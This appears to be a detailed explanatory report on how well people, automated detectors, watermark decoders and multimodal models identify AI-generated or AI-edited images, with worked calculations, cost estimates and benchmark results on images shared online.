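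A similar programme called DISCERN-AI takes 15 to 20 minutes. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people, in which participants' accuracy rose from below chance to above it after the training. A shortened version still had an effect 20 days later. Computer models that used the same cues reached 94% accuracy and beat the trainees, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). The faces came from StyleGAN2, an earlier version of the generator in Gray's study. Many current generators can produce a lopsided or forgettable face on request, so these cues may not work on their images.

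Training on more varied pictures has helped modestly. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US intelligence analysts on portraits, full-body pictures and group scenes. Between two rounds of 40 images, an expert spent half an hour showing them typical faults, including waxy skin, impossible objects and inconsistent shadows. The paper reports a gain of 9 percentage points overall and 14.2 points on photographs.

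Those figures look too high because of how the researchers calculated them. One group of analysts judged image set A before training and set B afterwards, while the other did the reverse. The 9 points are the difference between the two groups' changes. If training helped both groups equally and the sets were equally difficult, that difference would be zero, so it mostly reflects one set being easier. Using the paper's coefficients to compare trained and untrained analysts on the same images gives a gain of about 6 points on one set and 5 on the other. Split by image type, the gain is roughly 8 points on AI images and 3 on photographs.

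The smaller estimate fits the rest of the paper. Analysts with no experience in digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year 5.4 and those with more than a year 2.0, an average of 5.5 across the three groups. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, with a slight, statistically insignificant lean towards answering "AI". So the training helped analysts tell the images apart without making them reject more photographs. By contrast, the training in Chen and colleagues (2025), which the paper cites, improved people's accuracy on GAN faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real faces by 5.

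Forensic experience also seems to help, though each group had only about ten people. Before training, intelligence analysts without forensic experience scored 62.7%, those with less than a year of it scored 74.5%, and those with more than a year scored 73.9%. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues note that members of the public visiting a website had scored about 75% on the larger collection these images came from. Even the analysts with forensic experience therefore had no clear advantage over the public.

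### Asking several people

An organisation with more reviewers could show each picture to several of them and go with the majority. This works when people make different mistakes, but many of them make the same ones. In Pavão's test, the share of correct answers ranged from 26% for the most deceptive image to 87% for the easiest. If five people voted independently on each image, the majority would be right about 98% of the time on the easiest but only 11% of the time on the most deceptive, compared with 26% for a single reviewer. Extra votes therefore improve accuracy on pictures that most people already get right but reduce it on the most convincing fakes.

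Gray and colleagues cite two experiments that combined several people's answers about synthetic faces. Combining answers helped in one experiment but didn't help typical viewers in the other. Discussion may work better than voting, because someone who spots a malformed object can point it out to the others. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, supports this, although its full title adds the qualifier "For Now".

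### Quick review and full verification

These results suggest that quick human screening would work poorly for large numbers of images. Suppose reviewers get five seconds per picture and match the Northwestern participants, with 77% accuracy on both real and synthetic images. In a queue of 1,000 pictures, 10 of them synthetic, they would catch about 8 fakes and wrongly flag about 228 photographs, so roughly 97% of their flags would be wrong. Reviewers who knew that fakes were rare would probably flag fewer photographs but also miss more fakes. Adding staff would speed up the screening without changing the error rates.

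Professional verifiers start with a caption, an account and often an event that other people saw, but participants in the tests had none of these. Participants were also told to look for AI images, which people scrolling through a feed are not usually doing. So the scores probably underestimate what a professional can establish with time and access to sources, and overestimate how often ordinary users notice a fake.

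Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues describe a case in which examining the image was almost irrelevant. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had examined the bridge. The inspection delayed 32 services, but it would have shown whether the bridge was damaged however realistic the image was.

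Outside evidence can mislead people too. Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, found that searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. Trained verifiers should do better, but none of the studies above measured how often they reach the right answer after a full investigation. They also need something to investigate. If a portrait has no earlier copies, recognisable location or reachable photographer, they have little to examine except the picture itself, and there is only weak evidence that experts are better than other people at judging an image from its appearance alone.

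## How automated detectors work

People who judge a picture by its appearance rely on visible faults, such as waxy skin or an impossible object. A detector can also use statistical patterns in the pixels that are too faint for anyone to notice. Developers train it by collecting photographs and AI images, labeling them, and adjusting the program until its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

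### From picture to verdict

Most detectors contain a neural network that takes a small square image, so the program first has to shrink a larger picture or cut a piece out of it. Shrinking a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224, a common size, keeps the whole scene but leaves about 0.4% as many pixels, and fine traces of a generator may disappear. Cropping preserves those traces, but a square of 504 by 504 pixels covers only about 2% of the same picture. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector called B-Free that scores several such crops and averages the results.

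The network then converts the pixels into features, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that describe the picture. A few may correspond to something a person could name, like a smooth texture, but most do not.

The next step turns the features into a score. *SSAFE* (2026) describes one of the simplest ways to do this. The program multiplies each feature f by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the sum s into the range from 0 to 1:

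s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If an image had only three features, with values of 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, and the weights were 2, 1 and 0.5 and the constant −0.75, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.75 − 0.75 = 1.4. This would give a score of about 0.80. SSAFE flags any image that scores 0.5 or more, so it would label this one "fake". Training finds the weights and the constant that best separate the labelled examples.

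### Signals that detectors use

Detectors differ mostly in how they obtain their features. The oldest approach uses low-level traces that the generator leaves in the image. Many generators produce a small or compressed version of a picture and then enlarge it, which can leave a faint, regular pattern across the pixels. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns, shows this pattern as peaks at particular frequencies. According to Guillaro and colleagues, synthetic images also have less content than photographs at intermediate frequencies.

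Different generators leave different traces, so a detector trained on one may miss images from another. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more images made with default settings does little to solve this, because those images cover only a small part of what even one generator can produce. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on photographs and on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. They then adjusted the generator so that its images fooled the detector, while penalising changes that made the images look less realistic, and retrained the detector with these harder images included. One round of this raised the detector's average balanced accuracy across seven test sets by 14.6 percentage points. Two more rounds added only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

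A second approach uses features from a large, general-purpose vision model. DINOv3, for example, learned its features from a huge collection of unlabeled images. The detector's developers leave such a model unchanged, or "frozen", and train only a small classifier on its features. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests this with DINOv3 and several models that match images to text. The researchers shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and took all the synthetic training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The classifier still worked on images from other diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

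Two papers offer possible explanations for why models that nobody trained for forensics are so useful in detection. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) suggests that DINOv3 responds more to broad structures across the whole picture than to local faults, which would explain why shrinking the picture does less harm than one might expect. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) suggests that models trained on captioned pictures may have learned what AI-generated pictures look like before anyone built a detector from them, because some captions on the web identify pictures as AI-generated. If so, these models will presumably do worse on generators released after their developers collected the training pictures.

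Researchers disagree about whether to leave the vision model frozen. Guillaro and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 68.5% with a classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, and 95.2% when they retrained the whole network on the same images. They think the frozen model's final features mostly describe a picture's subject and omit fine traces. *Unleashing the Potential* reports that a simple classifier on frozen DINOv3 features can beat specialised detectors. The newer model may explain some of the difference, and the training images probably matter too. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) calls how much to adapt the model an open question.

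Reconstruction methods use a generator to test the picture. DIRE, an early example, turns a picture into noise with a diffusion model, turns the noise back into a picture, and measures how far the result differs from the original. Generators tend to reproduce synthetic images more accurately than photographs, so a small difference suggests the picture is AI-generated. DIRE still needs a classifier to interpret these differences, and that classifier was trained on 40,000 photographs of bedrooms and 40,000 synthetic images. AEROBLADE, which needs no training, uses only the part of the generator that compresses and restores a picture, and compares the result with the original patch by patch.

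*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) points out that reconstruction-based detection depends on which generator does the reconstruction, so it may fail on images from an unfamiliar one. It also gets weaker as synthetic images look more like photographs. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, try to recover some of the signal by using the difference between reconstruction errors instead of a single error. Dense foliage is harder to reconstruct than a blank wall, whether or not AI made the picture, and subtracting one error from another should remove some of that irrelevant variation.

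Patch methods address a different weakness, which is that a local fault can disappear when a detector summarises the whole picture. If 5 of 256 patches contain a fault, averaging over all the patches reduces its effect to about 2%. Faults that raise a feature in some patches and lower it in others may cancel out. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the patches separate. A frozen DINOv2 model describes each patch, and a small network, trained on both photographs and generated images, converts the descriptions into features that depend less on what the picture shows. The program then compares the picture with a set of reference photographs. The score is a constant minus twice the picture's average similarity to the references, so less similar pictures score higher, and the program flags any picture whose score exceeds a threshold.

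Multimodal models can check whether a scene makes sense, looking for errors such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a hand that passes through a cup. In *GenShield*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on 66,000 image-text pairs, mostly from an existing collection of real and AI-generated pictures with written explanations. Given a picture, the model writes a verdict, a caption and an explanation. They also trained it to repair faulty AI-generated images, on the theory that learning to correct faults would make it better at noticing them.

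Written reasons help a human reviewer, who can look at the shadow and see whether the model is right. But the model has learned to write explanations that resemble its training examples, so a plausible explanation does not prove that the shadow led to the verdict. FOX, the system in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, separates detection from explanation. Its developers train the detector first and then freeze it, and a later stage describes the evidence in words on request.

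### How training data can mislead a detector

A detector learns whatever separates the real images from the synthetic ones in its training set, including differences that have nothing to do with AI. Photographs usually come as JPEG files, a format that discards some detail to save space, while researchers often save synthetic images as PNG files, which keep every pixel. A detector trained on such a collection can score well by recognising JPEG compression. It would then mistake many fakes on social media for photographs, because platforms tend to compress whatever people upload. GenImage, a widely used collection, has this problem, so Cao and colleagues compressed all of its synthetic images before using them for testing. Resizing only the photographs, as the makers of another collection did, causes the same problem.

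The subject of the pictures can mislead a detector too. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary detector on real cats and AI-generated dogs, then tested it on real dogs and AI-generated cats. Its performance dropped sharply because it had largely learned to tell cats from dogs. Real collections have less obvious imbalances, but these can still change a detector's result. Guillaro and colleagues found that a detector's scores for images from the generator DALL-E 3 could fall on either side of the threshold between "real" and "fake", depending on which collection of photographs the images were meant to match.

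B-Free tries to remove these differences by making each fake from a photograph. Guillaro and colleagues took 51,517 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and gave each one to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the mode that normally fills in a missing area. They marked no area as missing, so the generator redrew the picture with the same content. In a second version, they had it replace an object with another of the same kind, such as one dog with another, and in a third, with something different. They also made a copy of each version with the original background restored, which gave six fakes per photograph, or 309,102 in total.

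Since a photograph and its redrawn version show the same scene, the detector cannot use the subject to tell them apart. The fakes with restored backgrounds also teach it to respond to small altered areas. During training, the researchers blurred and compressed pictures from both groups so that the detector would not rely on how a file had been processed. They then tested different versions of the training set on images from seven generators and three social media platforms.

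| Fakes in the training set | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 61.9% |
| Photographs redrawn by the generator | 81.4% |
| Redrawn, plus an object replaced with a similar one | 92.2% |
| The same, plus objects replaced with different ones | 95.2% |
| The same, plus noise, rescaling and other distortions | 96.4% |

The network was the same throughout, so the gain of more than 34 points came entirely from the training images. Even the worst version usually gave fakes higher scores than photographs, but it missed many fakes because their scores were still below 0.5. The network did worse when Guillaro and colleagues trained it on D3, a larger but less carefully matched collection with images from four generators. Its balanced accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 95.2% when trained on their own images from one generator.

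All of B-Free's fakes come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its developers expect it to fail on a future generator that works completely differently. They also warn that someone could design an image to fool it.

### Reading a watermark

Detecting a watermark is easier, because the company that runs the generator has deliberately put a signal into the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google's SynthID works. After a generator finishes a picture, a network called the encoder changes the pixels slightly. A second network, the decoder, can later estimate whether those changes are present. The encoder doesn't depend on how the generator works, so Google can use the same watermark for many generators.

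The developers train the encoder and decoder together. The encoder marks some images, and the program distorts both marked and unmarked images at random by cropping, rotating, compressing or recolouring them. The decoder has to tell the two groups apart. Training penalises its mistakes and limits how much the encoder may change a picture. A stronger mark survives more distortion but is easier to see. To check that the mark was invisible, staff looked at marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick the marked one. The target success rate was usually between 40% and 60%, close to guessing.

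The mark can also carry a message. SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, can store 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, enough to identify which company's generator made it. A detector that works from pixels alone can seldom be that specific. The SynthID decoder still produces a score, and the developers set its threshold using images of known origin. The decoder can also abstain if the score is ambiguous.

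A detected watermark is much stronger evidence of AI generation than a high score from an ordinary detector, though false alarms are possible. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that an image was made without AI. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in October 2026, with a warning on the site that it is not a general AI detector (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple will follow. Images from other companies' generators carry no SynthID mark, nor do images that a participating company's generator made before the company adopted the system. Heavy editing or compression can also make the mark undetectable, and someone can remove it deliberately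 by having another AI model redraw the picture.

Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are synthetic, and half of those come from generators that add a watermark. If the decoder finds all 50 watermarks, the remaining 950 pictures still include 50 synthetic ones. A negative result therefore reduces the chance that a picture is synthetic from 10% to about 5%. If the person who made the picture deliberately chose a generator without a watermark, a negative result provides no evidence about whether it is synthetic.

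The wording of results can overstate what a check shows. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, says that if the Gemini app finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, though another company's might have. This is too strong even for Google's own AI, because the same page says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. Unlike the website, the app recognises only Google's marks. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) says that Gemini checks for the mark and also uses "its own reasoning". A user who asks whether a picture is real may therefore get a mixture of a watermark reading and a multimodal model's opinion, and should find out which of them supports the answer.

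### Time and cost per image

The argument for automation depends on a detector costing far less than a person. The size of a detector's network gives an estimate of the computation it needs. A large vision model such as DINOv2 has about 300 million adjustable numbers and performs roughly two arithmetic operations with each of them for every patch of the picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

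2 × 300 million × 256 ≈ 154 billion operations per picture

A rented graphics processor that costs $2 an hour and performs 100 trillion useful operations a second would score about 650 pictures a second, so scoring a million would cost a little under a dollar.

A detector that preserves fine detail needs more computing. Covering a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes 48 crops of 504 by 504, each with 1,296 patches. That is about 243 times as much work, so the same processor would score two to three pictures a second, at roughly $200 per million. A person who earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each picture costs about $170,000 per million. At a million pictures a day, the automated check would need about five processors, and the human check would need more than 1,000 people. The detector estimates cover only computing, at assumed prices, and a company that buys the service would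 pay more. Even at ten times the estimated cost, the detector would still be far cheaper.

Other methods reduce that advantage because they need more computation. Reconstruction with a diffusion model is slow because the program has to run a generator for every picture it checks. If it takes 20 steps to turn the picture into noise and 20 to turn it back, the program makes 40 passes through a large network before classification begins. A multimodal model repeats much of its computation for each word fragment it writes, so a system like FOX, which writes an explanation only on request, could save a lot of computation when most pictures don't need one.

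Watermarking moves some of the computing needed for detection to the generator's owner. Gowal and colleagues aimed to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture. They expect decoders, which check for the watermark, to run far more often than encoders, which add it, because platforms and search engines check most of what people share. Decoding speed may therefore matter more. Running a quick decoder first and a more robust one afterwards can save time.

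Individual users can often check an image for a watermark for free, but the Gemini app allows only about 10 image checks in any 24 hours, and Rijo reports that the terms of the SynthID website ban bulk checking by software. Neither can serve a platform that handles a million pictures a day, which would need its own arrangement with Google.

### A mathematical limit on detection

Better training and more computing cannot help a detector if synthetic images have the same statistical properties as photographs. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two groups differ. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of images, between the probability that a synthetic image belongs to the set and the probability that a photograph does. TV is 0 if the two groups are statistically identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

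The images that a detector flags are one such set. The chance that a synthetic image belongs to it is the detector's recall, and the chance for a photograph is its false positive rate. So at any threshold:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

The usual summary of performance over all thresholds is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. Under the limit above, the best possible curve starts at a recall of TV, rises in a straight line to 1, and stays there. The only area missing from the full square is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so:

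AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² ÷ 2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) derived this bound for AI-generated text, but the derivation does not depend on the data being text. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The table gives the best results any detector could achieve at three values of TV.

| TV | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
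| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |

When the total variation distance (TV) between photographs and synthetic images is 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.875. If it wrongly flagged 1% of photographs, it would still miss about half of the fakes. Compressing or shrinking all the images in the same way can reduce TV but cannot increase it. A watermark increases TV by giving synthetic images a property that photographs almost never have.

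The bound does not show how close today's generators are to that limit. Nobody can calculate TV directly, because that requires knowing how likely every possible image is, but a detector's test results can give a minimum. B-Free reached an AUROC of 0.993 on images from the generator FLUX, which implies a TV of at least about 0.88 between those images and the photographs in the test, allowing for sampling error. TV counts every difference between the two groups, so some of that distance may come from subject or file format rather than from the generator.

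## How accurate detectors are on images that circulate online

Detectors score above 95% on some collections of online images and little better than guessing on others. The high scores are mostly on images that people openly shared as AI art. Scores are much lower on images that journalists and fact-checkers have exposed as AI-generated or AI-edited.

### The best results

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) describes a competition to build detectors that still work on damaged images. The organisers collected 108,750 photographs and made 185,750 synthetic images with 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. They wrote the prompts from descriptions of the photographs and matched the two groups' image sizes and JPEG compression, so that detectors could not easily rely on subject or file format. They distorted half of the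 test images with up to five random changes, such as blur, noise and compression.

Twenty teams submitted valid entries. The winners, from the Chinese company Ant Group, combined six DINOv3 networks and reached an AUROC of 0.997 on undistorted images and 0.972 on distorted ones. The ninth-place team reached 0.995 on undistorted images but only 0.834 on distorted ones. The runner-up was nearly as good as the winner and is inexpensive to run. It scores 2.2 images a second on one processor, or about $250 per million images at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

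The organisers set no threshold, so the results include no recall or false positive rate. The competition also covered only images generated from text, not edited photographs. The organisers kept commercial generators such as Nano Banana out of the training images they supplied, but the winners added their own images from Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image. That was a sensible choice, but it means the winning score partly reflects performance on generators the detector had seen in training.

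The PE-SMP detector has the best published results on images collected from the internet. Guo, Wang and colleagues built it on the frozen features of Perception Encoder, a general vision model (*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026). They sorted the training images into 16 groups by content and learned two reference points for each group, one for photographs and one for synthetic images. The detector scores a new image by whether it is closer to the photographic or the synthetic reference points, giving more weight to the groups it resembles. All the synthetic training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

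The detector PE-SMP had a balanced accuracy of 98.3% on WildRF, 96.7% on CommunityAI, 96.1% on Chameleon and 95.0% on SocialRF, four image collections. The best of 11 other detectors scored 14 to 27 percentage points lower, depending on the collection. But the AI images in Chameleon and CommunityAI come from sites where people display AI art, such as Civitai, and SocialRF's come from searches for AI-art hashtags. Many of these images look like photographs, but someone who adds an AI-art hashtag is not trying to pass an image off as a photograph.

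The results may also depend on small design choices. Guo and colleagues compared settings on Chameleon, and the final detector uses the ones that scored best. With 64 groups instead of 16, accuracy fell to 73.9% because the detector flagged about half of the photographs as AI-generated. It still ranked AI images above photographs almost as well, so the main problem was that many photographs scored above the threshold.

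Two research groups got very different results from simple classifiers on frozen DINOv3 features. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 94.0% on the same four online collections. Guo and colleagues averaged about 61% and 53% with two sizes of DINOv3. Both groups trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the gap may come from the size of the model or from which of its features they used.

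### AI images from fact-checks and news reports

For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for AI images by following news events and online claims. Their collection contains 600 images that AI generated or edited and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They used GPT, Gemini and Qwen models to search news sites, fact-checks and social media posts, and GPT to draft a label for each image. Human reviewers then checked evidence specific to each image, such as the creator's admission, the original photograph, a visible generator mark or a published investigation. The collection excludes images whose origin was uncertain.

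No detector chose the images, so the selection does not directly favour any of the systems tested. It does favour fakes that somebody has exposed, because those nobody has noticed are missing. Lead Stories alone supplied 131 of the 600 fakes. The photographs are less varied, with 378 of the 638 coming from Australia's ABC and the American network ABC News.

Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems. The ten visual detectors, which output only a score, had an average balanced accuracy of 58%. Six multimodal models trained specifically to find fakes averaged 60%, and eight general multimodal models averaged 73%. The table shows some of the results.

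| System | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Average on eight other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General multimodal | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% | not tested |
| Kimi-K3 | General multimodal | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General multimodal | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% | not tested |
| UniGenDet | Specialist multimodal | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% | 77.3% |
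| B-Free | Visual detector | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% | 86.9% |
| OmniAID | Visual detector | 30.8% | 5.8% | 62.5% | 90.9% |
| PE-518 | Visual detector | 22.8% | 1.7% | 60.6% | 95.0% |
| PGC | Visual detector | 15.5% | 14.6% | 50.5% | 76.2% |

Every visual detector did worse here than its average on the other collections, and PE-518, which had the highest average there, lost 34 points. A lower threshold would not solve this, because PE-518's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.566, which means it could hardly rank the AI images above the photographs. B-Free's AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.747, so it kept some ability to tell them apart.

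General multimodal models can use world knowledge to judge an image. Kimi-K3 flagged one of the fakes, a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation mentioned that the sign had survived the January 2025 wildfires. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked consistent with a real fire. Some models may have learned about particular fakes from published fact-checks, in which case they would do worse on new ones.

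These models also benefit from text around the picture. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues tested both the original post or collage and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping lowered the general models' average recall by 12.8 points. It fell by 44.8 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and words about the claim. The scores in the table come from the cropped versions, so they exclude much of this help. A newsroom that has the whole post might get better results.

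On 222 of the 600 AI images (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 systems labeled the image real, and on eight images all of them did.

Still, different kinds of system make some different mistakes. B-Free caught 79 of the 240 images that Gemini missed, so flagging every image that either system flags would catch 439 of the 600, or 73%. Together they wrongly flagged at most 30 photographs, so their combined balanced accuracy would be at least 84%, better than any single system. But this pair was chosen after the results were known. Yu and colleagues tried all 80 pairs of a visual detector and a general model, and only 35 had a higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone, because the extra false positives often outweighed the extra fakes caught.

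Yu and a co-author also belonged to the team that won the NTIRE competition, but the winning detector is not among the 24 systems. It might do better than the other visual detectors because its developers trained it on edited images and on images from newer generators.

### Falling recall on Community Notes images

Chrysidis and colleagues tested three visual detectors and three multimodal models on images from the Community Notes collection described earlier. They used all 10,866 images labelled AI-generated from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images from the same years, which served as the genuine photographs. GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy, at 69.9%, and B-Free was the best visual detector, at 62.4%.

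Recall fell over time for every system. The table gives recall for four of them in the first and last half-years, along with their false positive rates for the whole period. Those rates changed little over time.

| System | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (visual detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free (visual detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
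| Gemma 3 (multimodal) | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (multimodal) | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

By late 2025, RINE flagged AI images only slightly more often than it flagged photographs.

The labels are less reliable than those in WildAIGC-Bench because they depend on the volunteers' notes and on Gemma 3's reading of them. A manual check agreed with 91% of the AI labels, but a person who reads a mistaken note may repeat its error. Gemma 3 was also one of the systems tested, and it had the highest recall. It was given only the image in the test, but it may still have had an advantage on labels it had helped to assign.

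Wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain the decline. Suppose RINE always caught 74.7% of real AI images and flagged 30.5% of photographs. For its measured recall to fall to 39.3%, about 80% of the images labelled AI-generated in late 2025 would have to be photographs:

(74.7 − 39.3) ÷ (74.7 − 30.5) ≈ 0.80

A smaller rise in wrong labels could still account for part of the fall.

The low false positive rates in WildAIGC-Bench may be too optimistic for social media. B-Free wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the photographs in that collection, but 27.8% of the miscaptioned photographs on X. Some of the X images may have been edited, but the manual check agreed with 92% of the miscaptioned labels, so editing probably explains only part of the difference. Another possible reason is that people had copied and reposted the photographs on X, while many of those in WildAIGC-Bench came from news galleries.

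### Why detectors miss these images

New generators are one cause. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, which introduced FOX, reports AUROC separately for 14 generators. The table shows results for six of them. It compares RINE and B-Free as their developers released them with the versions that the FOX researchers retrained on a newer collection called XPlainVerse.

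| Generator | RINE | RINE, retrained | B-Free | B-Free, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.836 | 0.838 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Midjourney 5 | 0.757 | 0.951 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Adobe Firefly | 0.707 | 0.860 | 0.999 | 0.821 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.427 | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.832 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.294 | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.789 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.335 | 0.938 | 0.967 | 0.929 |

The original RINE scored below 0.5 on the three newest generators, so it usually rated photographs as more likely to be fake than the generated images. B-Free had trouble detecting images from OpenAI's generators but not from Nano Banana Pro, which suggests that a generator's age matters less than how closely its traces resemble those in the training images. The photographs in the tests on the three newest generators also came from a different collection, which may explain part of the drop in scores.

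Compression and other damage separately reduce accuracy, because they can remove the traces left even by a generator that the detector knows. When Guo and colleagues compressed test images to JPEG quality 50, PE-SMP's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 93.2%. The best of the six other detectors in that test got about 71%. Strong blur reduced PE-SMP's accuracy to 85.9%, but resizing hardly affected it. Yu and colleagues also tested the visual detectors on RRDataset, whose makers sent images through social platforms and photographed them on screens. B-Free detected 48% of the AI images in RRDataset, but 94% of those in Synthbuster, a collection of unprocessed generator output.

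A screenshot can add text and buttons around the picture, which leaves fewer pixels for the picture when the detector shrinks the whole file. Cropping the 126 posts and collages in WildAIGC-Bench raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5 points, and AIDE's rose from 12% to 35%. But at least three quarters of the systems of each type failed on 96 images, and 84 of those images had nothing around them to crop, so clutter is a minor part of the problem in this benchmark.

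Small edits are harder to detect because most of the picture came from a camera. The Chinese outlet Dazhong News reported that someone had submitted an edited photograph as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. The original shows two vehicles parked in front of a shop, and the edit removed them. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.

Yu and colleagues tested detectors on 20 such pairs of an edited image and its original. Random guessing would get both images right in five pairs on average. Gemini did best, with both right in eight pairs, and PE-518 got both right in none. B-Free gave the edited image a higher score in 13 pairs but got both right in only four, because the two scores were usually on the same side of the threshold. A checker who has the original can see the change by comparing the two images, but checkers usually have only the edited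 one.

Some subjects may also be difficult because they were rare in training. In the opinion article *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments*, anlen and Wojciak (2026) argue that many detectors grew out of efforts to find manipulated faces and therefore struggle with floods, explosions and satellite views. Both work at WITNESS, which asks forensic teams to examine suspicious files. When those teams analysed the 2025 video of the supposed strike on Evin Prison, several warned that their tools relied on people being visible. The article also cites Barrington and Farid, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that even strong forensic systems could not reliably recognise AI-generated explosion videos. Adding a physics-based model and a classifier trained only on explosions improved the results considerably.

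Most of this evidence concerns video, and it applies less to the image detectors in the tests above, many of which were trained on everyday scenes and objects. Sixteen of the 24 systems accepted as real a fake aerial view of a hospital in Jamaica after a hurricane. But 22 also accepted a photograph of Australian ministers edited to add luxury clothing and logos, so fakes that show people can also be hard to detect.

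These causes often occur together. For example, a post on X may contain a compressed screenshot of an edited photograph. The Community Notes test cannot show how much of the fall in recall came from new generators and how much from changes in what people post. Processing an image to hide its origin can lower detection rates further.

### Whether retraining solves the problem

Retraining helps when the problem is a new generator. It raised RINE's AUROC from 0.294 to 0.748 on GPT-Image-2 and from 0.335 to 0.938 on Nano Banana Pro. It was less useful for B-Free, which improved on OpenAI's generators but got worse on Stable Diffusion 2 and Firefly. B-Free's average over all 14 generators fell from 0.933 to 0.914.

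Models often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *SAIDO* (2025) and *LiteUpdate* (2025) both describe it as an obstacle to updating detectors. It matters in practice because people still share images from old generators. A developer can avoid most of it by retraining on old and new images together, but *EvoKnow* (2026) points out that this means repeating the training and storing an ever-growing collection of old images. For a large company, the extra training and storage may well be a smaller problem than missed fakes.

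Knowing when to retrain is a more difficult problem. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose developers updated it whenever its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%. This works if they can generate test images themselves as soon as a generator comes out. Many common tests exclude some generators from training without regard to release date, so they don't imitate the arrival of new generators. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) recommends training on older generators and testing on newer ones, and does so with 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024.

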